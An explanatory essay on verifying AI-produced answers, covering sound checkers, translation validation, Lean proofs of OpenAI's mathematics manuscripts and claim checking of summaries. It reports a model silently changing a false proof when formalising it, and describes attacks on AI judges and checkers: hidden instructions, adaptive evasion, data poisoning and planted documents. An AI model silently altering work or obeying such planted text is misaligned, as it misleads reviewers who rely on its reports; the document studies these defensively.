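$$\text{for every } x, y, w:\quad V(x,y,w) = \text{accept} \;\Longrightarrow\; y \text{ is a correct answer to } x.$$

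If software passes on only the answers that a sound checker accepts, the combination satisfies Clark and Wilson's rule C5, even if the program that found the answers is buggy or malicious. That program may fail to produce a good answer, but the checker will reject any bad one. Someone still has to certify the checker, which is a few lines of code in this example.

The evidence for a "yes" answer can look different from the evidence for a "no". A hospital might ask whether it can divide its nurses between two shifts so that no two who quarrel work together. A finished rota proves that it can, and a ring of an odd number of nurses in which each quarrels with the next, such as three who all quarrel with each other, proves that it can't. With three shifts, a rota still proves "yes", but nobody knows a kind of short evidence that can prove every "no".

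Finding the evidence can also take far longer than checking it. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the standard model of such problems, in which the prover's time may grow exponentially with the size of the input, while the verifier's grows only polynomially.

### Translation validation

An ordinary compiler doesn't supply evidence that its machine code matches the source. CompCert solves this with a proof about the whole compiler. Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in 1998, leaves the compiler unverified. Instead, after every run, a program called a validator compares the source code with the compiler's output and tries to prove that they behave the same way.

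A compiler may replace division by 2 with a shift, which moves a number's binary digits one place to the right and is usually faster. Both turn 6 into 3. But for −3, division in C gives −1, while the usual shift gives −2. A validator should accept the replacement only if it can prove that the number being divided is never a negative odd number.

Sometimes the translation is correct but the validator can't find a proof. The programmer then has to switch off the optimisation or change the code, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

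A validator has to run on every program, whereas CompCert's proof covers all of them at once. But with a validator, developers can change the compiler without proving it correct again. This would be very useful for language models, which developers replace every few months.

The brief is also a translation, from ten reports into one page. But a validator needs an exact definition of what both texts mean, which exists for C and machine code but not for English.

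### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Amit and colleagues, applies the idea to learned models. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a fixed verifier, written by hand, questions the trained model about each answer it produces. The guarantee has two parts. For every input $x$ and every prover, including a dishonest one, a wrong answer gets through with at most a small probability $s$:

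$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts a wrong answer to } x] \le s.$$

The other part concerns how often the model $M$ succeeds. It is an average over a distribution $\mu$ of ordinary inputs:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[V \text{ accepts } M\text{'s answer to } x] \ge \beta.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9. A user with ordinary questions gets a proven answer at least nine times in ten. An attacker who chooses the questions might pick only those whose answers the model can't prove, leaving the user with no answers, but couldn't make the verifier accept wrong answers more often than $s$ allows. That limit also holds if someone has poisoned the model's training data, because the first condition covers every prover.

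The model has to learn to produce the evidence as well as the answer. If it answers 18 in the earlier example but gives the coefficients 4 and −4, the checker computes $4\cdot 252 - 4\cdot 198 = 216$ and rejects a correct answer.

Someone also has to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) notes that Amit and colleagues' method relies on a hand-crafted verifier, and studies learned ones. A learned verifier could handle tasks that nobody knows how to write a checker for, but its soundness would need separate evidence because it is itself a learned procedure.

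### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checkable evidence has been tried on a much larger scale in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which an author breaks a proof into steps so basic that a small program, Lean's kernel, can check each one. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, so it is the same for a language model's proof as for a professor's. OpenAI had used Lean on a smaller scale in August, when it published 249 pages with ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

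In October, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. People had to find any mistakes in the rest. Within a day of their release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised 14 others, with changes that included repairing proofs and correcting claims. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

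Even when Lean accepts a proof, it answers only some of a reader's questions.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow from the ones before? | Lean's kernel |
| Does the proof skip a step or assume extra axioms? | Lean can list these, but someone has to read the list |
| Does the formal statement say what the original problem asked? | A mathematician who also reads Lean |
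| Does the paper give the same argument as the Lean proof? | The same |
| Is the result new or important? | A specialist in the field |

A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement exactly as written, which may not be what its author meant. In Lean's main mathematical library, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a formula containing a fraction can have a meaning that a mathematician wouldn't expect. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

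Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof. One of the October papers claims a major advance on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the library's own definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this makes the statement hard to rig. A problem that needs many new definitions would be easier to rig, because a reader has to check all of them.

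**The paper.** A Lean proof can be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1,$$

which is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. At $x=0$ that product is −1, while $p(0)$ is 1. The model silently used the right factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

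They found similar mismatches in a proof OpenAI announced in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version uses five, which is a stronger assumption and gives a weaker result, so Lean never checked the paper's estimate.

The theorem may still be true. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Once someone has checked the Lean proof's statement, readers can rely on the proof to know whether the theorem holds, but mathematicians can't rely on it to reuse the paper's estimate.

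Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating ordinary language faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for all programs, but programmers often prove that particular programs stop. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect translator but doesn't show how often real ones fail.

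Results have varied widely. In May 2026 a paper from Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the work was full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and experts judged it a success. By November the company needed only 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, so human checking isn't flawless either. Quanta Magazine reports all of these cases.

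Faster production shifts the work of checking to readers. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

### Checking a summary claim by claim

A summary has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. The usual substitute is to compare each claim with its cited source, in three steps. Suppose the brief says, "A technician found that the alarm failed twice, and the manufacturer has since fixed it [report 10]."

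1. The software splits the sentence into separate claims. One is that a technician found that the alarm failed twice. The other is that the manufacturer has since fixed the alarm.
2. It looks in report 10 for the passages that bear on each claim.
3. It tests entailment, which means asking whether the claim follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither.

A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, normally does all three steps, and each can go wrong. When splitting the brief, the model has to work out that "it" means the alarm, and it has to keep qualifications. If it shortens "one forum user says the battery fails" to "the battery fails", it will test a claim that isn't in the brief.

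Finding the right passage can be hard because one paragraph may support a claim that the report as a whole doesn't. For example, report 10 might say in one paragraph that the alarm failed twice and in the next that a nurse had muted it.

Entailment depends on small differences in meaning. If a technician reports that a pump's alarm failed to sound on 3 March and again on 9 March, it follows that the alarm failed in March, but not that this model of pump has an unreliable alarm, since the technician may have seen only one pump. A summariser can easily replace the first claim with the second, and a checker can easily miss the change.

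A fixed program can do part of this work by searching the cited report for any words the brief puts in quotation marks and rejecting the brief if they aren't there. The program has to allow for differences in spacing and quotation mark style. It should also search only text a human reader would see, or it might confirm a quotation from a hidden sentence.

Even an exact quotation can mislead. The model could quote "the alarm fails at low flow rates" from a report's sentence "We found no evidence that the alarm fails at low flow rates". The program could require whole sentences, which would prevent this trick but not the one with the muted alarm. A brief made entirely of whole sentences from the reports, each with its source, would need no entailment test. The model would only choose and arrange the sentences, although it could still choose badly.

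### What a checker's accuracy means

The contradiction checker in ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 system that removes documents whose answers conflict with the rest, scored about 91% on a standard test. That score alone isn't enough to predict how many bad claims the checker will miss.

Suppose a service produces 1,000 claims, of which 50 have no support in the sources. A checker catches 45 of these, or 90%. It also wrongly removes 38 of the 950 supported claims, or 4%.

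| | Unsupported | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Left in | 5 | 912 | 917 |

The share of unsupported claims falls from 5% to $5/917$, or about 0.5%, which is a large improvement for readers. The checker's accuracy barely reflects this improvement. It was right about 957 of the 1,000 claims, or 95.7%, but a checker that approved everything would score 95%, because 950 of the claims were sound. To judge a checker, the hospital needs to know both the share of unsupported claims it catches and the share of sound claims it removes, measured on text like the hospital's own.

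Small rates also add up over a page. If a brief contains 20 of the surviving claims and the errors fall at random, the chance that it has at least one unsupported claim is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{5}{917}\right)^{20} \approx 10\%.$$

Without the checker it would be 64%.

Nearly half of the 83 removed claims were sound. The sound ones could include a cautiously worded warning that appears in only one report, so showing removed claims to a person would be safer than deleting them silently.

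All these rates describe ordinary mistakes. An attacker will try to make errors like the five that get through, and may be able to test wordings in private until one passes. The checker also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker could write in a planted report that the report confirms whatever the brief attributes to it.

The competitor may not need any of this, because a false claim stated plainly in the planted report passes even a perfect entailment test if the brief repeats it accurately and cites the report.

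Citations are still worth checking, because the EBU and BBC's study of news answers found that missing and wrong sources were common. A correct citation also lets the buyer see that the battery story comes from an anonymous forum post.

### Omissions and emphasis

A claim checker checks only the claims in the brief, so a brief that leaves out the technician's warning still passes. Similarly, a checker that tests only whether the answer divides both numbers accepts 9, even though a larger common divisor exists. For the greatest common divisor, the numbers 4 and −5 solve this problem by proving that no common divisor is larger than the answer. Nobody has found similar evidence that a summary leaves out nothing important.

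The software could run the comparison in reverse by splitting the ten reports into claims and looking for each one in the brief. If every report made 15 claims and the brief had room for 20, at least 130 of the 150 would be missing even from a good brief. Someone would have to specify which omissions matter, which is the specification problem again.

Checking each sentence separately also misses misleading emphasis. The brief could open with the battery story and mention the alarm in its last line, with every sentence correctly supported. Two supported sentences can also imply an unsupported claim. "The ward began using the pump in May. Two patients died in June" implies that the pump was to blame. A checker that tests the sentences separately would approve both if each followed from a report, even if no report connected the pump to the deaths.

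### Can a model check a model?

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI agents can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. They write that a smart and secure system would have to check everything slowly, "because AI itself can't be used for this". In their view, an AI system can't verify its own integrity because the part that checks has the same weakness as the part it checks. They compare AI to an immune system that can't verify its own ability to recognise invaders.

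One reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. This is clearly true of the greatest common divisor and of proofs in Lean. An untrusted model can write a 199-page proof, and a fixed program can check every step. Similarly, an anonymous reader of the essay argued that a programmer can specify what software should do, a language model can write the code, and a theorem prover can verify it. But the checkers in these cases aren't learned models, so the cases don't show that one model can safely check another.

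Experiments with models as judges mostly support Raghavan and Schneier. Torrielli and colleagues swayed chatbot reviewers with hidden instructions, and Yang and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores without such instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested detectors against adaptive attacks, which usually got past them. Draganov and colleagues asked a model to find poisoned answers, and it missed nearly all of them.

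These tasks are harder than checking whether one claim follows from one passage. A persuasive author has many ways to sway a judgment of a paper's quality, and Draganov and colleagues' poisoned answers contained nothing visibly wrong. None of the four experiments tested an attack on a claim checker, so we can't tell from them how often such an attack would work. They do show that a model can lose accuracy when the text it judges comes from someone who wants to influence the verdict.

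A second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the same model writes and checks the summary, it may misread a passage the same way both times, and in the worst case all 50 unsupported claims in the example above would pass. A model from another developer should share fewer of these mistakes.

A model's verdict is much more credible when the model has to give evidence for it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October manuscripts, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A verdict like that, without an identified error, gives a reader little reason to believe either model.

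Bastounis and colleagues got more from GPT-6 Astra. They told it they were concerned about one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper and asked it to point out any discrepancies with the Lean code. In under four minutes it reported the mismatch between four derivatives and five, and cited the equation in the paper and the lines of code so they could check both themselves. It didn't matter whether the model was trustworthy, because a false alarm would have wasted only a few minutes.

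The hospital could likewise ask a second model to look for warnings that the brief leaves out and to quote each one exactly. A fixed program would check that each quotation appears in the reports, and a buyer would read a few sentences instead of ten reports. The buyer would probably see both the technician's warning and the competitor's story, and have to decide what to do about them. People make mistakes in such checks too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes these mistakes into account, whereas in the classical theory the verifier carries out every check exactly.

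The model should search each report in a separate prompt, so that it doesn't read the technician's report alongside any instructions in the competitor's post to ignore it. But every prompt must also include the brief, and the post may have influenced the brief's wording. If the model finds a missing warning, anyone can check the passage it quotes, but if it finds nothing, the buyer can't tell whether the brief is complete or the search failed.
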